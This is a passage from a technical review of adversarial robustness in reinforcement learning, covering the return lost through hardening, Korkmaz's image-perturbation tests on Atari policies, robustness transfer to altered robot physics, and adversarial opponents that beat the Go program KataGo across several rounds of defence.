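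The main results also leave out ATLA, PA-ATLA and GRAD policies, so they do not show directly that planning with beliefs is better than adversarial training. The attackers' 500 episodes, at most half a million steps, are a small search compared with the hundreds of attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained for each policy in 2021.

### The cost in nominal return

A hardened policy may lose less return under attack partly because it earns less without one. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept 69% of its nominal return under PA-AD, but that return was only 3,632, about half the ordinary policy's 7,117. Increasing the penalty did not solve the problem on Hopper. With the largest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried, the policy earned only 1,436 without an attack, and no setting matched ATLA's return under attack.

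Whether adversarial training is worth the lower return without attacks depends on how often attacks occur. The lowest returns measured for the HalfCheetah policies were −660 for ordinary PPO, 2,512 for SA-PPO and 3,840 for PA-ATLA. If attacks reduce returns to these values, SA-PPO has a higher average return than ordinary PPO only when attacks affect more than about 52% of episodes. For PA-ATLA, which has a nominal return of 6,289, the threshold is about 16%. A stronger attacker could change both thresholds.

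One cause of the loss in performance is that the same ε can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover even when an attacker hides almost everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible, however long the agent trains. An agent that never gets across receives no reward to learn from, and something similar may have happened to the Hopper policies that ended with a return of 6.

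Their training method therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the state. An attack ξ is permitted only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_min(s, a) + α[ Q(s, a) − Q_min(s, a) ]

Here Q is the best achievable value without an attack, and Q_min is the best achievable value under the worst attack. If Q = 20, Q_min = −10 and α = 0.3, a value of at least −1 must remain achievable under the attack. In deep reinforcement learning, a trained critic estimates the return for different attack sizes, and training uses these estimates to choose the size.

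The parameter α also determines how much nominal return the agent should give up for safety. Roughly, a safer action is preferable when it raises the worst-case return by more than α/(1 − α) times the nominal return it gives up. With α = 0.3, a detour that lowers the nominal return by 10 points must raise the worst-case return by more than about 4.3 points. In a small grid world where the attacker altered the agent's movements, standard worst-case planning was so cautious that the agent avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

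Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α preserved nominal performance and produced policies that resisted a wide range of attack sizes better than policies trained with a fixed size or random sizes. This addresses a weakness of ATLA and PA-ATLA, which each train for one chosen ε. But resisting attacks of many sizes is different from resisting an attacker that searches better at a single size, which SA-PPO and ATLA failed to do against PA-AD.

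## Experiments with changes outside the limit

The attacks in the last section all stayed within the limit used in training. A camera slipping by a degree, or a robot picking up a heavy load, may cause a change far beyond any such limit. In Atari games, hardened policies failed when the picture changed slightly, sometimes in cases where ordinary policies did not. On simulated robots, however, policies trained against disturbances often coped better than ordinary ones with a changed mass or friction.

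### Six changes to an Atari picture

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared ordinary Atari policies with policies hardened by SA-DDQN or RADIAL. All of them used double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, but they are forms of regularised training.

The tests applied six changes to the pictures:

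- *Brightness and contrast.* Each pixel value s becomes αs + β.
- *Compression.* The picture loses fine detail and gains faint blocks and ripples, as in a heavily compressed photograph.
- *Blur.* Each pixel takes the median value of the k × k pixels around it.
- *Rotation.* The picture turns about its centre by a few degrees.
- *Shift.* The picture moves by one or two pixels.
- *Perspective.* The picture tilts slightly. The size of the change is the furthest distance that any corner moves.

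None of these changes requires the policy's weights or gradients. But the settings differ between games (the rotation is 1.4° in BankHeist and 5° in TimePilot), so Korkmaz presumably chose them by looking at their effect on scores.

To compare games with different scoring, Korkmaz uses an impact score:

I = (score without change − score with change) / (score without change − lowest possible score)

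If a change reduces a Pong policy's usual 21-point winning margin to zero, the change has an impact of 21/42 = 0.5. An impact of 1 means that the policy loses every point.

The second measure estimates how visible a change is to a person. It is called LPIPS, and it passes both pictures through a separate image-recognition network and compares the activations inside:

P(s, ŝ) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ cₗ ⊙ ( yₗ(s) − yₗ(ŝ) ) ‖²

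Here yₗ(s) is the normalised activation of layer l at one position on its Hₗ by Wₗ grid, the inner sum runs over all positions, and cₗ is a fixed set of weights. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The measure agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity, though mostly for photographs, which look very different from Atari screens.

Korkmaz first tried the changes on ordinary policies in five games and compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's action. In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the simple change had a smaller perceptual distance than the attack. In Pong, a perspective change with a distance of 0.014 and the attack with a distance of 0.613 both lowered the score to about −21. One of the exceptions was blur in BankHeist, which had a distance of 0.167, compared with 0.066 for the attack.

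Korkmaz describes the changes as visually imperceptible, but that is hard to accept for some of them. The brightness settings only make sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255. In BankHeist, α = 1.2 and β = 40 turn a pixel value of 100 into 160, a change of 60 brightness steps, while the SA-DDQN training limit is one step. In Riverraid, α = 2.4 and β = −275 turn every pixel below 115 black.

### Hardened and ordinary policies under the same changes

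Korkmaz then applied the same settings to hardened policies in two of the games. The table gives the impact on each policy. The perceptual distances come from the first test, which used ordinary policies.

| Game | Change | Distance | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Brightness and contrast (α = 1.2, β = 40) | 0.031 | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| BankHeist | Compression | 0.024 | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
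| BankHeist | Perspective (1 pixel) | 0.040 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | Blur (5 × 5) | 0.167 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| BankHeist | Rotation (1.4°) | 0.052 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| BankHeist | Shift (1 pixel each way) | 0.049 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Brightness and contrast (α = 1.7, β = 40) | 0.219 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Compression | 0.251 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
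| Pong | Perspective (3 pixels) | 0.014 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Blur (3 × 3) | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Pong | Rotation (3°) | 0.102 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Shift (2 pixels and 1 pixel) | 0.246 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the 24 results for hardened policies, 23 show an impact above 0.8, and most are at or near 1. Resistance to changes of one brightness step did not carry over to images shifted by a pixel or two.

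Blur in BankHeist is a large exception, since the SA-DDQN policy lost almost none of its score while the ordinary policy lost nearly all of it. Hardened policies also did somewhat better under blur on Pong, but SA-DDQN's advantage of 0.195 could be chance because its result has a standard error of 0.123.

This table gives little support to the stronger claim that hardened policies are *less* robust than ordinary ones. The hardened policy did worse in 11 of the 24 comparisons, better in 8 and equally well in 5. Its largest disadvantage was 0.038, for compression on Pong, equivalent to losing by 21 points instead of about 19. Its largest advantage was 0.980. The settings were strong enough to ruin the ordinary policies, so the hardened ones could hardly have done worse.

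The claim therefore depends on a further test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Brightness shifts with β from 3.1 to 20 had an impact close to 1 on a hardened policy and a negligible effect on the ordinary policy. The smallest of these shifts, 3.1 steps, is only about three times the size of the changes that SA-DDQN trains against. Korkmaz reports that the hardened policies were less robust than the ordinary ones over a wide range of strengths.

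### How far the result generalises

These results refute the idea that hardening a policy against small pixel changes makes it robust in general, and a single failure would have been enough to do so. They also show that hardening can come with a new weakness, since the ordinary policy withstood brightness shifts that made the hardened one collapse.

Two games are too few to show whether this usually happens. The ten runs behind each figure may be episodes of a single trained policy, since Korkmaz averaged ten episodes of each policy in an earlier paper. If so, they measure one network precisely but don't show what a second round of training would produce. On the robots, Zhang and colleagues guarded against lucky runs by reporting the median of many. A similar experiment on a dozen Atari games, with changes that start small and grow until the ordinary policy fails, would test the general claim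 much better.

The evidence therefore indicates that, compared with normal training, these two methods can make a policy more fragile under some changes, particularly in brightness, and less fragile under others, such as blur. The general statement that they make policies less robust than normal training does is too strong.

### The frequency explanation

Korkmaz's explanation uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A checkerboard of single pixels has a very high frequency, and a gradual change from dark to light has a low one. The Fourier transform splits a picture of I by J pixels into waves:

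F(u, v) = (1/IJ) Σᵢ,ⱼ s(i, j) · exp( −2π√−1 · (ui/I + vj/J) )

The energy at frequency f is the sum of |F(u, v)|² over all waves for which the larger of u and v is f. Adding β to every pixel changes only F(0, 0), the average brightness, so this shift has the lowest possible frequency.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbations that changed the actions of ordinary and SA-DDQN policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The perturbations stayed within 1/255. Those for the SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies, which suggests that SA-DDQN training made the policies less sensitive to fine detail and left them relatively more sensitive to broad changes.

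In the same paper, Korkmaz reports that the attack overcomes SA-DDQN's certified defence within the certified limit. No attack within that limit can change an action that has a valid proof, so this one must have succeeded either in states without a proof, which are common in RoadRunner, or on networks that differed from the certified ones. In Freeway, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of their policy trained with convex relaxation, so Korkmaz probably attacked a different network there.

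In a second test, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the policy lost, by its own estimate, when its action changed as a result. Korkmaz summarised each map of losses by the sum of its entries divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels matter equally and the others not at all, this ratio is √n. On Pong it was 49.8 for the ordinary policy and 2.0 for the hardened one, which correspond to about 2,500 and 4 equally important pixels. In RoadRunner, the two policies were also sensitive to pixels in different places. Those that affected the ordinary policy lay in several rows, in a part of the screen that the agent can't reach, while those that affected the hardened policy formed a column elsewhere. Korkmaz concluded that hardening removes some sensitivities and creates others.

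The 2023 paper also reported how the six changes affect different frequencies in the image. In Riverraid, the Carlini–Wagner attack added high-frequency energy, compression removed high-frequency energy, and the brightness and perspective changes reduced low-frequency energy. According to Korkmaz, training that concentrates on high-frequency perturbations makes a policy more vulnerable to perturbations in other frequency bands.

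This fits the collapse under brightness shifts. It also fits the SA-DDQN result for blur, because removing fine detail should not affect a policy that ignores it. But RADIAL gained nothing under blur in BankHeist, and compression, which also removes fine detail, hurt both hardened Pong policies slightly more than the ordinary one.

There is also a theoretical difficulty, because the training limit does not exclude low frequencies. Making every pixel one step brighter is a permitted change, and a certificate for the limit covers it. If training neglects low frequencies, the reason must be that small low-frequency changes do little harm to an ordinary network, so the penalty has little to correct, while larger ones are outside the limit. That is plausible, but the frequency measurements only show that hardening and a shift towards low frequencies occur together. One could test the cause by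 training policies with larger permitted changes at low frequencies and checking whether the weakness to brightness disappears.

### Robots with a different mass or friction

There was reason to expect transfer on the robots, because *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* treats errors in the simulator's physics as extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force that opposes motion at the point of contact. A torso that is half a kilogram heavier presses down with about 5 newtons more, although it is also harder to accelerate. Training a policy to resist a range of pushes therefore partly prepares it for a heavier body.

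Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL, their method of training against a learned adversary, and 50 with plain TRPO, all at one standard mass and friction. They then tested the policies with a different torso mass, a different friction, or both. Their graphs show higher returns for the RARL policies on Hopper and HalfCheetah at most combinations of mass and friction, while the plain policies' returns fell significantly when friction changed. They left out the Swimmer robot because changing the mass or friction hardly affects it.

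Unlike many hardened policies in the last section, the RARL policies lost little or no return when there was no interference. On HalfCheetah, the best RARL policy had a return of 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best plain policy. On Walker2d, the best RARL policy was also ahead, with 5,854 against 5,418, but on Hopper it was slightly behind, with 3,590 against 3,614.

Pattanaik and colleagues found that training on false observations also made agents more robust to altered physics. They averaged 100 episodes over four random seeds for each combination of physical parameters. The transfer from false observations to altered physics is less obvious, but one possible reason is that a misled agent takes bad actions, gets into trouble and has to learn how to recover.

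The size of the benefit depended on the difficulty of the task. In MountainCar, it was greatest when the engine was only just strong enough to get the car out of the valley. No policy could succeed with a weaker engine, and success was easy with a stronger one.

Transfer to new physics is not evidence that a policy can resist a determined attacker, though, because a change in mass is not chosen to target the policy's weak points. The Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues trained by a similar method did worse than an ordinary one under a learned attacker.

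### Later tests of transfer

Some recent work is less favourable to RARL. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) compared several methods on robots with altered mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, giving each method the same amount of experience and the same network size. Outside the training range, ordinary PPO collapsed and RARL was unstable. A policy trained on randomly varied physics also got worse, but more slowly. The paper's own method held up best, though papers tend to report results that favour the method they propose.

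The instability seems to come from training the policy and the adversary against each other. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the policy and then disturb it so strongly that training breaks down. The problem can also arise without neural networks or complicated robots. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which RARL had trouble converging even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory.

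The broadest comparison is more encouraging. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones under 220 changes, nearly all of them physical, such as altered gravity, body shape or motor strength. They trained each method with five seeds and scored it on a scale where 0 is usually a random policy and 100 is an expert or another reference. On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. For Hopper, the mildest changes alter each physical parameter by 10% and the most severe by 40%.

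Many of the 14 methods are not adversarial training, so the comparisons with each method's own starting algorithm are more informative:

| Online methods compared with their base algorithm | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA, full ATLA and one method without attacks | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| RARL and randomly varied physics | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |

ATLA trains only against false observations, so the first row is consistent with the transfer that Pattanaik and colleagues reported. But Chen and colleagues, following the published settings, trained ATLA for about 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for only 2 million, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The second row groups RARL with a method that trains directly on altered physics, without an adversary.

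In a separate test on Hopper, the full version of ATLA did best under changes to the observations and to the actions, though it had not trained for changes to the actions. Policies trained on randomly varied physics did best when the physics changed or their actions arrived late. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of change a method is designed for does not reliably predict where it will do well. Even the strongest methods kept less than half of their normal score when several changes occurred at once.

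These experiments do not replicate Korkmaz's comparison, because the benchmark contains no Atari games and neither SA-DDQN nor RADIAL. It does test altered images on one robot policy, which turns camera images and instructions into movements and had no special hardening. Strong blur cut this policy's performance to a third of normal. Brightness changes altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. For Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy in BankHeist, blur was the harmless change. Evidently, neither the type of change nor how much it alters the pixels is enough to predict the damage without testing the policy.

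### Why the two sets of results may differ

How well robustness transfers may depend on how similar the new change is to those used in training. A heavier torso resembles the pushes that RARL trains against, but shifting a picture by one pixel changes the pixels at the edge of a bright object by far more than the one brightness step used in training.

The training methods also differ. RARL, ATLA and Pattanaik and colleagues' method run disturbed episodes, in which the agent reaches awkward states and practises getting out of them. SA-DDQN and RADIAL only make the network's output steadier, so if a rotated picture still changes the action, the agent has had no practice in dealing with the consequences.

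No experiment so far distinguishes between these two explanations. A fairly simple way to do so would be to train Atari policies on attacked episodes, without the penalty, and then apply Korkmaz's six changes. The attack would have to be mild enough for the policies to learn, because the adversarially trained DQNs in the previous section played Pong much worse than an ordinary DQN even without interference.

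### The dispute over the stated limit

A defender of SA-DDQN can object that these tests are unfair because the method is designed to resist changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. A proof for that limit remains true even if the policy performs badly on a rotated picture. If tests may ignore the limit, no defence can pass them all, since a test could blank out the screen. A fixed limit also lets researchers compare methods and measure progress.

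Korkmaz replies that the limit was meant to represent changes too small for a person to notice, and that it does this badly. By perceptual distance, some rotated or tilted images are closer to the original than images altered by the attacks researchers usually study. Rotations and tilts are also much easier to produce. A loose camera mount can rotate the picture, whereas an attacker who computes perturbations needs access to the policy's input in real time and often to its weights. Korkmaz pointed out in 2021 that Zhang and colleagues had claimed robustness to natural noise as well as to attacks, so it is reasonable to test ordinary disturbances.

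The objection is correct about what a certificate guarantees, but it does not help someone choose a policy to deploy. That person needs to know which disturbances will occur and whether the hardened policy handles them worse than the ordinary one. A collapse under slightly brighter images matters to them even if the method was never guaranteed to prevent it. For the same reason, the gains on robots count in favour of RARL even though its training game did not include changes in mass.

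The difficulty goes beyond Atari. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), earlier robust methods assume that somebody has chosen a set of disturbances for which a robust policy will also do well in use. Researchers could choose wider sets than they usually do. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction produce only 25 versions of a picture, so the policy's action can be checked on all of them, much as Everett and colleagues did for the position of the Pong ball. Rotation and brightness each add only one number to search over. But a set that includes conditions harder than any that occur in practice can make a policy too cautious, like the grid-world agent in the last section.

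## Experiments with opponents trained to beat one agent

The rules of a two-player game limit what an attacker can do, so researchers don't have to choose an ε and justify it as realistic. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, playing against current or past versions of themselves. Self-play resembles adversarial training because the opponent keeps improving, so it might be expected to produce robust policies. Several groups have tested this by freezing a trained agent and training a new opponent to beat it.

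### A runner that falls over by itself

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes its own body and the position of the other's joints.

Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it with PPO. Because the runner was fixed, the blocker faced an ordinary decision process, as a learned attacker on observations does, and training it did not require the runner's weights. After 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner, the new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the blocker that came with the runner.

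The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. To check that the runner's observations were responsible, the researchers replaced its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of episodes against the new blocker. Against the normal blocker, where seeing the opponent is useful, it lost 78% of episodes.

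Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of episodes, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. The blocker's position had to be optimised through training. The attack was less successful in a sumo game, where a player who falls loses at once. There the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two.

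Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Retraining against only this blocker made the runner lose its ability to play against the normal one. Retraining against both preserved most of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had. They still lay on the ground, but now they tripped the runner up. Gleave and colleagues saw this as some progress, because the attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner and had to touch it. They suggested continuing the process with a growing pool of opponents.

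These robots were not very good at their games, so they might have been easy to beat for that reason alone. Experiments in Go tested a much stronger victim.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

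KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. For any position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and gives each legal move a probability P. The program combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages along the path. In simplified form, the search follows the move with the highest value of

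Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of move a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to position s, N(s, a) is the number of those visits that continued with a, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search to moves with a high probability but few visits.

This search can miss a dangerous move if the network gives it a very low probability. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.9 and the dangerous one 0.001, and both have the same estimated value. The search tries the dangerous move only after about 900 visits to that position. If the position lies several moves ahead, it receives only a fraction of the total visits. More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but does not guarantee that it finds every dangerous move.

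KataGo learns by self-play, which trains its network to predict the moves its search favors and the winner of each game. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one KataGo network from December 2023 plays at a superhuman level with only 64 visits per move.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against a frozen KataGo network from June 2022. Their attacker could get the network's output for any position but could not read its weights. It used a tree search like KataGo's, except that on KataGo's turns it took the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. The attacker started with random weights and played against a weak early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it was matched against a later version or one with more search.

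The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing when that could change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

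Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a very different opponent. This opponent builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, as an amateur would. But KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed this estimate only one move before the capture.

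This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Self-play had made KataGo stronger than any human, but had not taught it to handle this attacker, which loses to amateurs playing ordinary Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the leading Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won a game against KataGo in July 2026, Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

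### KataGo's own adversarial training

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began running 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker by continuing its training against the newer networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days on V100 graphics processors. The fine-tuned attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

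Tseng and colleagues continued this work by training attackers against later networks. In the table, each attacker's share of compute includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's compute, relative to KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 47% |
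| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Same cyclic attacker | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | New fine-tuned cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Same cyclic attacker | 9% | 56% |

Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks. In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning to produce the attacker that builds a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

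In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo plays a move that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. A group of the attacker's that had seemed lost then survives, which can decide the game. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reported that the network's output in these positions does not change when the repetition rule does. Similar shapes occur in normal games, where they are harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore the rule. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, and KataGo usually finds it with more search.

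The same developer, Wu, offered an explanation for why cyclic attacks persist. Rings can differ in size, in the number of liberties, in whether the inner group can survive and in many other ways, and self-play rarely produces any of the enormous number of combinations. An attacker finds one or two combinations that work and keeps using them, so training on its games leaves most of the others uncorrected. Wu had earlier used extra starting positions to correct KataGo's play in a notoriously difficult opening, but an opening covers a much narrower range of positions.

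### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's defence used a small number of prepared positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive version, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it.

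The defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. They also stayed resistant to earlier attackers, probably because the training data still contained games against them. They therefore avoided the forgetting that can make two players cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

After nine rounds, the final attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had used 26% as much compute as the defender, if the defender's total includes the compute used for the attackers it trained against.

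Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to use rings. It still learned a cyclic attack, this time with a long ring whose parts KataGo connects at the wrong moment, filling its own last liberty. With less than 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other attacker started from the final version of the original and won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

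The final attacker's 59% shows that the defender was not nearly safe at 4,096 visits, though a tester with only the two weaker attackers might have concluded that it was. Both had stopped improving, and more training might or might not have helped. The original cyclic attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against far more search.

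### Defenders that only looked robust

The same problem arose within the nine rounds. The table shows how much training each side received and the most visits the defender used while the attacker trained. The researchers raised the visit count only when the attacker won often enough.

| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
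| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

If the experiment had stopped after round 8, the defence would have looked like a success. In round 1, 238 GPU-days of attack training were enough to reach 1,024 visits, but in round 5, 862 GPU-days reached only 32 visits. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games against the defenders they were trained to beat at 16 visits or more.

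The attacker from round 9 also beat every earlier defender, even at high visit counts. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 therefore had weaknesses that the attackers trained against them had not found. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers probably kept refining the first strategy that had some success. The attackers in rounds 6 and 8 also had fairly short training runs.

The round 9 attacker inherited the training of all the attackers before it, and partway through the round the researchers changed several settings so that the defender played in training more as it did in tests. Because the attacker had these advantages, we cannot rule out that the middle defenders were somewhat harder to beat. They were still beatable, and their good results reflected the attackers' training as much as the defenders' own strength.

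The researchers also had trouble training the gift attacker, which dragged out games until they reached the limit of 900 moves, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point this happened in 59% of games. The attacker stopped only after the researchers made such games count as worse than an ordinary loss.

### A network that sees the whole board

KataGo's networks in these tests were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe and apply it wrongly to a large ring. In a transformer, by contrast, every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer.

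Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a transformer from scratch, using only its own self-play games. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

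The transformer also misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 by 11 points. In a position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional design, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers seems to help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two and reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a test on cyclic positions from the 2023 attack. KataGo's own defence showed that a program that resists an old attack can still lose to a newly trained one.

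In 2026, the KataGo project released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is little evidence of how they would perform against attackers trained to beat them, since the convolutional versions were also very strong in ordinary play.

### What the win rates measure

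An agent's exploitability in Go is how far its win rate against the best opponent falls below 50%, if each player takes Black in half the games. The May 2024 network won 44% of games against its attacker at 65,536 visits, so its exploitability at that visit count is at least about 6 percentage points.

By this measure, the final attacker's 42% win rate against the round 9 defender gives no useful bound, because the defender won more than half of the games. At 4,096 visits the attacker won 59%, but the June 2022 network, which had no special training against this defender, won 66% with the same number of visits, which is a better bound. The defence had somewhat reduced the defender's ordinary playing strength, although the defender was still clearly superhuman.

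The attackers' results are surprising because of how they won and how little compute their training took. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three other standards. A *human-robust* agent does not lose through mistakes that a competent human would consistently avoid. *Training-compute robustness* is the compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly extra search improves the agent's results against an attacker.

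None of the defended agents met the human standard. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt at imitating the large-ring attack, and beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. The gift attack was much harder to copy. Pelrine managed it when KataGo had one visit, but not when it had 256 or 512.

Defended networks took more compute to attack. Training the original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, while training the one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 in total, and it won less often. But KataGo's own training compute had almost doubled, so the attacker's compute fell slightly as a share of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. In the nine-round experiment, that share rose to 26%. The extra protection is doubtful at low visit counts, because the attacker that started from an early version learned to beat the final defender at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker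 had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in those nine rounds, compared with 282 for the defenders. Repairing a known weakness takes little compute, but a developer who wants to repair weaknesses before somebody else finds them also needs the compute to search for them.

### How far the evidence reaches

The attackers in Go could query a copy of the victim's network as often as they liked. This is realistic for open-source programs, but a company can limit access to a private one. Limiting access may not help much if different programs share the same weakness, because an attacker could develop a method on a public program and try it on a private one. Without any retraining, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have used the attack against several more.

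The detailed evidence on repeated defence comes from one game and one family of training methods, in which an agent plays itself and learns to imitate its own tree search. There is some evidence from outside KataGo, but it involves the same family of methods. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65% of Go games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits. The robot experiments used a different learning algorithm but only one round of retraining.

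The defences were also fairly small. Less than 1% of KataGo's self-play games were devoted to attack positions. The nine defence phases used 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the network they started from. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The later experiments do not rule this out, but they show that the amounts tried so far were not enough.

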